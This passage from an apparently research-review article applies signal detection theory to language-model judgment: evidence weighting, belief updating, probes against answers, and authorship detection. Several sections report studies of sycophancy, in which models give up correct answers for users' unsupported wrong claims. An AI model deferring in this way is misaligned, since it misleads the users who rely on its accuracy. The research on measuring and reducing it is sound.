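A model's updates can go in the wrong direction, be as large for irrelevant findings as for relevant ones, or be too large or too small for all findings. Errors in size alone do little harm to discrimination. If a model starts every case from the same probability and triples every weight, its probabilities become too extreme, but the cases stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Giving weight to irrelevant findings lowers d'. If a relevant finding alone would give a d' of 2, adding an irrelevant finding that varies just as much and gets the same weight leaves the distance between the curves at 2 but increases their spread to √2, so d' falls to 1.41. With three such irrelevant findings, d' falls to 1. If the model gives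 a single irrelevant finding a quarter of the relevant finding's weight, d' is 1.94.

### Findings ranked by experts

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark that tests direction, relevance and size separately. Each case states a biological hypothesis that a real experiment has already settled. The model sees up to 16 findings from other experiments, but not from the one that settled the hypothesis, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

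The cases come from three domains. Bioinformaticians with doctorates and publications in the relevant fields ranked the kinds of evidence in each:

| Domain | Hypothesis | Evidence, from most to least relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | Drug D raises (or lowers) the activity of gene G in cancer cell line C | Same drug, other cell line; drug with the same mechanism; different drug, same cell line; genome-wide summary for D in C; unrelated control |
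| Gene dependency | Cancer cell line C needs gene G to grow | G in related cell lines; G in other cell lines; a partner gene of G; a drug that targets G; the state of G in C; unrelated gene |
| Genetic associations | Variant S influences trait T in a stated direction | Other variant in the same gene, same trait; other variant in the gene, related trait; S and a related trait; S and an unrelated trait; neighbouring gene, same trait; unrelated variant and trait |

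Igoe and colleagues measured how models update on evidence by asking them for the probability of each of 256 hypotheses per domain, first with no evidence, then with one finding, then with two, and so on. The change in log-odds at each step is the weight the model gave to the finding just added. They compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the open model Qwen3-30B with and without written reasoning, and three versions of Ibis0, which is Qwen3-30B after further training on the same kind of case.

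On average, every model raised the probability after a supporting finding, lowered it after a refuting one and changed it little after an inconclusive one. The genetic domain has no refuting findings, because its source catalogue lists only reported associations. After 16 findings, the net movement towards the right answer ranged from 1.4 decibans for Claude Opus 5 to 4.4 for Qwen3 without reasoning. These movements would raise the probability of the right answer from 50% to 58% and 73%, respectively.

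The models did less well on relevance. Igoe and colleagues correlated the size of each update with the experts' ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning agreed best with the experts, with correlations of 0.22 for drug responses, 0.37 for gene dependency and 0.18 for genetic associations. A second version, which outputs a number directly from its internal state, forecast the outcomes more accurately, but its correlations were only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.09. Qwen3 without reasoning made large updates and had a correlation of 0.07 for drug responses.

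An AUC would be easier to interpret, because it is the chance that a random relevant finding moves the model more than a random irrelevant one. The paper doesn't report one, but the correlations can be roughly converted. If there were only two grades of relevance, split 60 to 40, and no ties, a correlation of 0.18 would correspond to an AUC of 0.61 (a d' of roughly 0.4), and a correlation of 0.37 to an AUC of 0.72 (a d' of roughly 0.8).

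Even an ideal judge would have a correlation below 1, because the experts ranked kinds of experiment, not results. In the drug domain, 88% of the findings are inconclusive, and an inconclusive result may deserve little weight even when it comes from the most relevant kind of experiment. Ties lower the correlation further, because models that write a probability as text often repeat the previous one. Without reasoning, Ibis0 repeated its previous probability in 68% of updates. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute correlations.

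The models' disagreements with the experts followed a pattern. In the drug domain, every model gave too little weight to findings about other drugs with the same mechanism, and every model except Ibis0 gave too much to genome-wide summaries, which bear only indirectly on a single gene. Claude Opus 5 gave these summaries more weight than specific measurements. In the genetic domain, the models gave more weight to findings about the same variant and a different trait than to findings about the same gene and the same trait. On gene dependency, they mostly agreed with the experts. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranking may be wrong where all the models depart from it in the same way.

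### Updates that are too large

Igoe and colleagues checked whether models update by the right amount by comparing updates with outcomes. If a model weighs evidence correctly, a hypothesis that has just gained 6 decibans should have four times the odds of being true as one that started from a similar probability and barely moved. They plotted the actual change in odds against the weight the model gave the evidence and measured the slope. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

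Every slope was below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning, and the highest was 0.89, for Ibis0 without reasoning, the only model whose margin of error included 1. At a slope of 0.13, a finding that moves the model's probability from 50% to 80% should have moved it only to about 54%. Part of this overreaction is an artefact, because the generative models generated words partly at random, which added chance movement between one probability and the next and pulled the slope towards zero. Chance cannot explain all of the overreaction, because the version of Ibis0 that outputs a number directly involves no random choice and still had a slope of 0.41.

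The order of the findings made a small difference. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting finding at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among ten, with the same neutral findings filling the other places. An ideal judge would state the same probability each time. The number-output version of Ibis0 gave the finding 1.0 deciban more weight when it came first, enough to turn 50% into 56%, and Qwen3 without reasoning gave it 0.7 decibans more. Claude Opus 5 gave it 0.3 decibans less when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Written reasoning shifted weight away from the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

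Combining evidence caused larger errors. The researchers took a supporting finding, reversed its result to make a refuting version, and showed the model each alone and then both together. If weights add up, the pair should shift the model's log odds by the sum of the two separate shifts. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.5 decibans on average, a factor of almost 6 in the odds. Qwen3 with reasoning missed it by 2.9 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3. A small miss is not necessarily an error, because weights add up only when the findings are independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis. Two opposite results from the same experiment may suggest that the experiment is unreliable, but that hardly justifies a nearly sixfold error.

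### The same answer backed by different amounts of evidence

A stated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose an ideal observer starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the observer gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead to 50%. If the next sixteen tosses bring only four heads, the probability drops to 30% in the first case and 43% in the second.

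Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this task to separate the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which they define as the number of new observations the prediction is worth. (This weight counts tosses and is not a change in log-odds.) They gave a model some old evidence, added m new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the old share of heads (a) and on the new share (S):

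w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues gave models either a record, which lists the outcomes of 64 coin tosses one by one, or a summary, which states how many were heads and how many tails. Both contain the same information about the coin. They chose records and summaries that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did the estimate move by a similar amount after both, and only when the question was about the next toss.

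Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered, though an ideal observer would use the same evidence for both:

| What 64 tosses were worth | Record, expected heads in 100 tosses | Summary, expected heads in 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
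|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Layout, which is irrelevant to the coin, also had strong effects. When Li and colleagues wrote the sixteen new outcomes on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line, three models hardly changed their predictions of the next outcome in response. Stating the new outcomes as a count moved estimates about twice as far as listing them.

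Written reasoning removed most of the difference between how models weighed a summary and a full record. When allowed to reason, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as worth about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running count of their evidence and work out its weight each time from the text in front of them. That would matter for AI agents that replace long records with summaries to save space, since a summary can preserve the current answer but change how the model reacts to the next piece of evidence. However, the experiment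 covers only coin tosses, where the right weight is known exactly.

### Text that should make no difference

Adding irrelevant text to a question directly tests selectivity, but a drop in accuracy could reflect either lower sensitivity or a shift in response bias. A model with a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold gets 84% right on a balanced test. If extra text lowers its accuracy to 76%, d' may have fallen to 1.41, as it does when the model gives one irrelevant finding full weight. Alternatively, the text may have pushed every answer towards no, moving c to 0.87 while d' stayed at 2. Distinguishing these cases requires hit and false-alarm rates with and without the extra text.

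Li and colleagues used irrelevant text as a control. They altered a model's internal activations so that it responded as if it had seen more heads or more tails than the record contained. After sixteen real tosses, at most 12% of this artificial difference remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for a difference that came from real records. A passage of similar length about a town library did not remove the artificial difference. Both models thus treated the tosses, but not the filler, as evidence about the coin. The filler still had some effect in Llama, where the artificial difference grew to about 1.6 times its original size.

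Models can also give weight to words that only resemble an argument. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, let models answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then challenged the answer. Some challenges only repeated that the user preferred another option. Others alluded to a reason without explaining it, for example by saying that the wording of the question ruled out the alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B gave in to 38% of the plain challenges and 72% of those with an empty reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 90%. Because the study's figures cover only challenges to correct answers, they don't show whether the empty reasons only lowered the models' threshold for changing an answer or also reduced discrimination. Discrimination would be unaffected if the empty reasons made the models equally more willing to accept valid corrections.

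### Pushback as a test of discrimination

A user's objection is evidence that can be right or wrong. If valid corrections are the signal and accepting an objection is the yes response, a model scores a hit when it gives up a wrong answer for the right one the user proposes, and a false alarm when it gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Researchers call excessive deference to users sycophancy. In signal detection terms, sycophancy means too many false alarms, which can come from a low threshold for changing an answer or from an inability to tell good objections from bad.

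A test that contains only bad objections can't separate discrimination from response bias, because a model that rejects every objection would get a perfect score. One part of *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems about forces in structures, has this limitation. In it, a student presents correct work and insists that it is wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, proprietary models rejected the correct work 12.4% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often (1.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often (25.5%). Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5% of the correct solutions but solved only 86.0% of the problems.

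*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores stubbornness separately from sycophancy. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 0.76 for stubbornness, and was the only model tested that both started with many wrong answers and kept them when given the right information.

Studies that measure both how often models are misled and how often they accept valid corrections can distinguish a change in threshold from a change in discrimination. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested models that take audio input. When users disagreed more forcefully, they misled the models more often, and the models accepted valid corrections at the same rate or a higher one. When both rates rise, the main effect is a lower threshold for accepting what the user says. The models were harder to mislead on school mathematics than on questions about sounds, and often easier to correct, which points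 to better discrimination on mathematics.

Giving models room to reason may help in a similar way. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models must answer briefly, caving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. When models can reply in full, the two no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Small details of a test can matter as much as the model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) counts changes towards the right answer separately from changes away from it. Moving an instruction from the user's objection to the original question reversed the difference it measured between two models.

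Two older studies contain enough numbers for a rough estimate of d', although neither calculates it. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggestion. GPT-4.1-nano got 68% right with no suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. Because the model had got fewer questions wrong than right, the gain amounts to 46% of those it had got wrong, and the loss to 22% of those it had got right. Treating these as the hit rate and false-alarm rate gives a d' of 0.67 and a c of 0.44. Both rates are net changes, so some individual answers will have moved the other way.

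A model can reach a d' of this size without judging whether the suggestions are right. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest from early 2025, with suggestions that were always wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B answered without written reasoning, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion on 51% of the questions it had first got right and 73% of those it had first got wrong. Treating these as the false-alarm rate and the hit rate gives a d' of 0.59, and the same calculation gives 0.39 to 0.76 for the other five models. Since none of the suggestions was right, this apparent discrimination must come from differences between the questions. Models are probably less sure of answers that turn out to be wrong, and so give them up more easily.

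An ideal judge would give a bare suggestion, such as "I think it's C", the same weight whether C is right or wrong. The suggestion contains no argument, so its weight should depend only on how reliable the speaker is. Everything the judge knows about the question belongs in the odds it assigns before hearing the suggestion. A good judge would still accept more valid corrections than invalid ones, because it tends to be less confident in its wrong answers. The judge has something further to assess only when an objection includes an argument.

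Feng and colleagues also found that models usually adopted fewer wrong suggestions when they reasoned in writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, written reasoning cut the adoption rate from 38% to 8% on questions the model had first answered correctly. But in Claude 3.5 Sonnet it raised the rate from 8% to 17%. Because all the suggestions were wrong, the drop in Qwen could reflect either better judgment or a general reluctance to change answers.

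### Sycophancy as updating on a source

If a model should weigh a suggestion by how reliable its source is, it should follow a textbook more readily than a user who offers no evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to users because they treat the user's word as evidence but give it too much weight, or because they are trying to please the user. They took questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option, and varied the claim's source.

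All four models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a professor and the user supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to side with the professor. But users had slightly more influence than a third party without credentials.

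To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models could use this information, with a separate task in which the best choice depended on who would see the response. The result counts against the idea that models withhold a correct judgment to please the reader. It does not rule out that training on human approval taught them to give users' claims too much weight.

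For two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues report how far a claim moved the log-odds of the option it supported. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, converted to decibans:

| Claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Right option, after a wrong first answer | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Wrong option, after a right first answer | 24.3 | 28.2 |

Right and wrong claims carry similar weight, as they should when a claim comes without an argument, but the amounts are wrong. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random deserves a weight of 10 × log₁₀(0.9 / 0.033), or 14.3 decibans. The user's wrong claims received 24.3 decibans, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 98.9% of the time. The weights for reliable sources are only 1 to 4 decibans higher, so the model barely distinguished a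 textbook or an expert from a user who offered no support. However, the log-odds may be too extreme in general. Qwen2.5-7B's shifts, at 71 to 108 decibans, are far too large to be literal measures of belief.

The speaker's reliability also suggests another way to define signal and noise. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer is warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. A claim from a trustworthy source is then the signal, and an unsupported claim from a user is noise. They report how often each model adopted the two kinds of claim, on a set where half the claims were right. The paper stops at the adoption rates, from which d' and c follow:

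| | Adopts a reliable source's claim | Adopts a user's claim | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 21% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 78% | 1.28 | −1.41 |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 was better at distinguishing the two kinds of source. Opus 5 tended to keep its answer whoever spoke, so its choices hardly distinguished them, while Sonnet 5 changed its answer too readily. The d' for Sonnet 5 is imprecise because 98% is close to the ceiling, and a rate of 97% would lower it to 1.11. Confidence in the first answer may also explain part of the difference in c, since a more confident model should change its answer less often.

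Attempts to reduce sycophancy mostly changed how willing models were to update. Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that warned models only against deferring to the user, and in open models they also adjusted internal activations. The models adopted users' claims less often, but they also adopted reliable sources' claims less often. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in the proprietary models and 0.90 in the open ones.

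The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism. In each open model, they identified 1,000 weights (a neural network's adjustable numbers), out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama-3.1-8B then gave way to the user 38% of the time instead of 57%, and its general abilities changed little. It also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when they were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with fresh examples reproduced 70 to 85% of the weights, so sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights.

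Removing these weights did not consistently improve discrimination. In Llama, the influence of a user's correct claims fell by half, from 25.7 to 12.8 decibans, while that of wrong claims fell by only a third, from 24.3 to 15.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, the influence of correct claims fell by 30% and that of wrong claims by 42%.

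## When a model represents the evidence but its answer does not use it

A model that discriminates badly may have failed to extract the relevant evidence from the text, or it may have extracted the evidence but ignored it or weighed it in the wrong direction when answering. Hit and false-alarm rates look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activations as well as its answers.

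### From cues to answers

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to a lens. A fact about the world shows itself only through cues, and the judge has to combine the cues into a verdict. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. The correlation between estimated and actual survival is called achievement. To explain it, researchers fit two regressions to the same cues, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out: one predicts the fact and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. The lens model equation combines them:

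r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is achievement, R_e is how well the cues predict the fact, R_s is how well they predict the verdicts, and G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. C covers any agreement that the cues don't explain. If R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.8 and C is 0, a judge with a G of 0.9 has an achievement of 0.43, and a judge with a G of −0.5 has an achievement of −0.24. The second judge has equally informative cues and is just as consistent as the first, but reads signs of one answer as signs of the other. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure whether interrogators in a Turing test weigh linguistic cues in the right direction.

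Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens into encoding, in which a language model turns the cues in a text into internal activations, and readout, in which it turns those activations into an answer. Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* cites work in which a decoder applied to neural activity distinguished stimuli more accurately than the subjects' behaviour did. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* traces confirmation bias to the readout step.

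### What a probe can prove

Researchers use probes to test the encoding step. They run the model on texts whose true class they know and record the activations at one layer and one position in the prompt. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from those activations, and test it on new texts. A high d' on the new texts means that a weighted sum of the activations separates the classes well.

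A model does not necessarily use the information its activations represent, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), activations clearly encoded the disposition requested in the prompt, such as an aversion to unequal outcomes, but how closely the models' choices followed it depended on the game. Pushing activations along a direction that detects a concept well can even have the opposite of the expected effect, as *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found in 15 combinations of model and concept.

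A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model computed the property being probed. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. It therefore requires two controls, a probe trained on random labels and the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may represent it in a more complicated form or at another position.

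*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much it can matter to control for surface features. When models wrote out conclusions to logical arguments, probes on their activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.82, but a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.95. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the errors could be spotted from the text alone.

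### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The human texts were students' chat messages, excerpts from a local journalist's articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. The chat messages were unpublished and the articles had probably never been online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. AI systems wrote a counterpart to each type of text on the same topics, and Laubrock cut all the chat messages to 25 words.

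The probes read the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, two thirds of the way through the network. They separated the classes well on all three sets of texts, while the models' answers mostly did not:

| d' | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models, median | −0.22 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
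| Answers of post-trained models, median | −0.71 | −0.21 | −0.03 |

The probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. But a simple word-frequency classifier matched or beat them, with a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. The probes had therefore found ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, not a deep understanding of authorship. This makes the poor answers more surprising, because the evidence was easy to find and still present at the position where the model forms its answer.

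Post-training made the answers worse on average. Given the same plain prompt, the post-trained version had a lower d' than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Averaged within each model family and then across the six families, the change in d' was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Across three wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but d' fell under all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, so the average does not predict what will happen to a particular model. Where developers had published intermediate versions, most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning.

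In a lens-model analysis of the chat messages, long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability pushed the answers of most post-trained models towards "AI". In this collection those features were more typical of the students, because the AI systems had been told to sound like friends in a group chat. G was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four post-trained models. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, though the study doesn't test this.

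With 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B on the chat messages, d' was 0.48 for the base model and −0.27 for the post-trained model.

### Why a threshold cannot push d' below zero

A negative d', like an AUC below 0.5, means the evidence is ordered backwards. In Laubrock's study, human texts received higher log-odds of "AI" than AI texts did. Changing the threshold has the same effect as adding a constant to every text's log-odds, so it leaves their order unchanged.

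The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. A model that gives the same answer to every text scores 50% on a balanced test. Moving the threshold of a model with this d' to the neutral point would make its answers more varied but lower its score to about Φ(−0.505), or 31%, if the two bell curves have equal spread.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that negative values can also come from sampling error or from response confusion, in which someone says yes when they mean no. Negative values are rare in people who understand the task. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, only 2 of 216 doctors had one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain Laubrock's worst results, since Gemma 3 and Qwen3 stayed below chance on the chat messages with all three prompts.

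Very unequal spreads can also produce a negative d' when a researcher calculates it from a single pair of rates. Suppose noise has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while signal has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. At a threshold of −1, the false-alarm rate is 84%, the hit rate is 75% and d' is −0.33, even though the AUC is 0.62. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* notes that curves fitted to reliable data don't show this pattern. Unequal spreads could not explain Laubrock's negative values, because those were calculated from the AUC.

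A model can order texts inversely without holding the right verdict and reversing it. Features that mark AI texts in a newspaper can mark human texts in a chat, so a model that applies one fixed rule to both will score above chance on one and below it on the other. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments in Gemma 3 and applied it to the chat messages, the probe's median d' was −0.46.

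### The case for misplaced thresholds

Villuri and colleagues argue that most gaps between probes and answers are threshold errors. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half were valid. Each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid, usually an added or removed "not".

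A probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Part of that separation came from the plausibility of the conclusions, because a probe still reached 0.82 when the premises were missing from the prompt. The model's own log-odds had an AUC of 0.89. All of these log-odds favoured yes, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others. On those, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Signal detection theory predicts the same accuracy from the d' of 1.72 they measured in the log-odds, since Φ(1.72/2) is 81%.

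The same pattern held across 90 combinations of five models and different prompts. Accuracy fell steadily as the average log-odds moved away from the switching point (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the small model's accuracy to 82%, mostly by shifting the log-odds back towards the switching point, since the AUC only rose from 0.88 to 0.89. The base version was already heavily biased towards yes, so post-training did not create the bias.

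Villuri and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this account. When they replaced yes and no with arbitrary letters, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's log-odds fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. An AUC this low means the model separated the classes almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong letters. Adjusting the threshold left its accuracy at about 50%.

The two studies therefore describe different faults, although either can produce a constant answer. The AUC of the log-odds distinguishes them. A high AUC means that the threshold needs to change, while an AUC near or below 0.5 means that the readout has lost or reversed the ordering. Laubrock's pilot tests of commercial models seem to include both faults. None of the four models called more than 16% of the AI chat messages AI-written. The confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini ordered the messages worse than chance (AUC 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt),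 but those of Claude Opus 4.6 ordered them fairly well (0.69 to 0.90), so a lower threshold would have helped only Claude Opus 4.6.

Audio models vary in the same way. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) separates two parts of the gap between what models answer and what a probe can decode. For Qwen2-Audio on a set of emotional speech recordings, applying a better decision rule to the model's own answer scores gained 0.197, and reading its internal states gained another 0.060. For Phi-4-MM on the same recordings, the better rule gained 0.075 and reading the internal states gained another 0.368.

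### Option order and stated base rates

Signal detection theory assumes that some changes to a task move the threshold without changing discrimination. Laubrock tested this by changing the order of the answer options and adding a sentence giving the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
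| Order of options reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence stating a 50% share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These averages ignore the direction of each change. Raising the stated share moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, 42 of them reliably. In the other 24, c could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons without such one-sided answers, c always shifted reliably, while d' did in 3. The assumption therefore holds approximately, but a change of 0.14 in d' is not negligible next to an average post-training effect of −0.34.

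When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the models did not move their thresholds by the ideal 2.77 in log-odds, a factor of 16 in the odds of "AI":

| Rise in log-odds (ideal: 2.77) | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |

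All the base models underused the base rate, as people usually do. Five of the six post-trained models overused it. In Gemma 3 12B, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 before post-training and about 56,000 after it.

Part of this increase reflects a change of scale, because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. The base rate moved the base models' log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations, and the post-trained models' by 2.0 to 5.3, measured against the spread between texts of the same class. The rise also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the base-rate sentence named the human share first. After post-training, the rise also varied from text to text, whereas a pure threshold shift would be the same for all of them. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence less as background information and more as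 a hint about the expected answer.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a different task. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on every base model reached 4.54, the highest d' that the test allowed, but the answers of four base models fell well short:

| d' of the answers | Base model | Post-trained model |
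|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base figures for Gemma 3 are less certain, because those models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on "True" and "False".

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. Apertus's d' was negative, so a new threshold would not have helped it, even though its answers look like a threshold error. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on statements without "not" to the negated statements, its d' was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probe's direction seems to track whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Bokaro and China don't belong together, so the true statement that Bokaro is not in China looks false. This may help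 explain the models' answers, but Laubrock did not check whether they followed this direction statement by statement.

On statements about miscellaneous facts, post-training changed most models' answers little. The base models' answers were already close to the probes on these statements (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so the models had little unused information for post-training to bring out.

### Where post-training changes the judgment

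Each position in a language model's prompt can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the last position, so information about a text has to pass through the positions after that text. Laubrock used two kinds of transplant between base and fine-tuned versions to locate the difference between them.

One experiment joined the lower layers of one version of Apertus to the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the base model had a d' of 0.43, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. A hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. Post-training had therefore changed more than the last steps before the answer. However, both hybrids scored outside the range between the two original models, so they show which layers can carry the difference but not where the model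 normally computes it.

The other transplant, activation patching, replaced the internal states at chosen positions. In both Apertus and OLMo 2, from layer 14 of 32 onwards, replacing the text's states had no effect on the authorship judgments, while replacing the states at later positions transferred much or all of the difference. This fits a change in readout. In the lower layers, replacing the text's states transferred 22% to 64% of the difference in Apertus, depending on the layer and the direction of the transplant, and none in OLMo 2.

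With negated statements, the pattern reversed between the two models. Inserting the fine-tuned states of the statement alone at layer 12 gave the OLMo 2 base model 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning, compared with at most 23% in Apertus. Post-training can thus change encoding as well as readout, even when a probe can decode the information perfectly both before and after.

### What 2,000 labelled examples can do

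Differences in the fine-tuning data may explain why post-training repairs one judgment and damages another. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. The search used fixed word patterns and could have missed some requests, so Laubrock also tested the effect of training data directly.

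The experiment started from the base version of OLMo 2. Every run used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some also used 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts. The labels on these judgments were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal texts are AI-written.

| d' of the answers | No judgments added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
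| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

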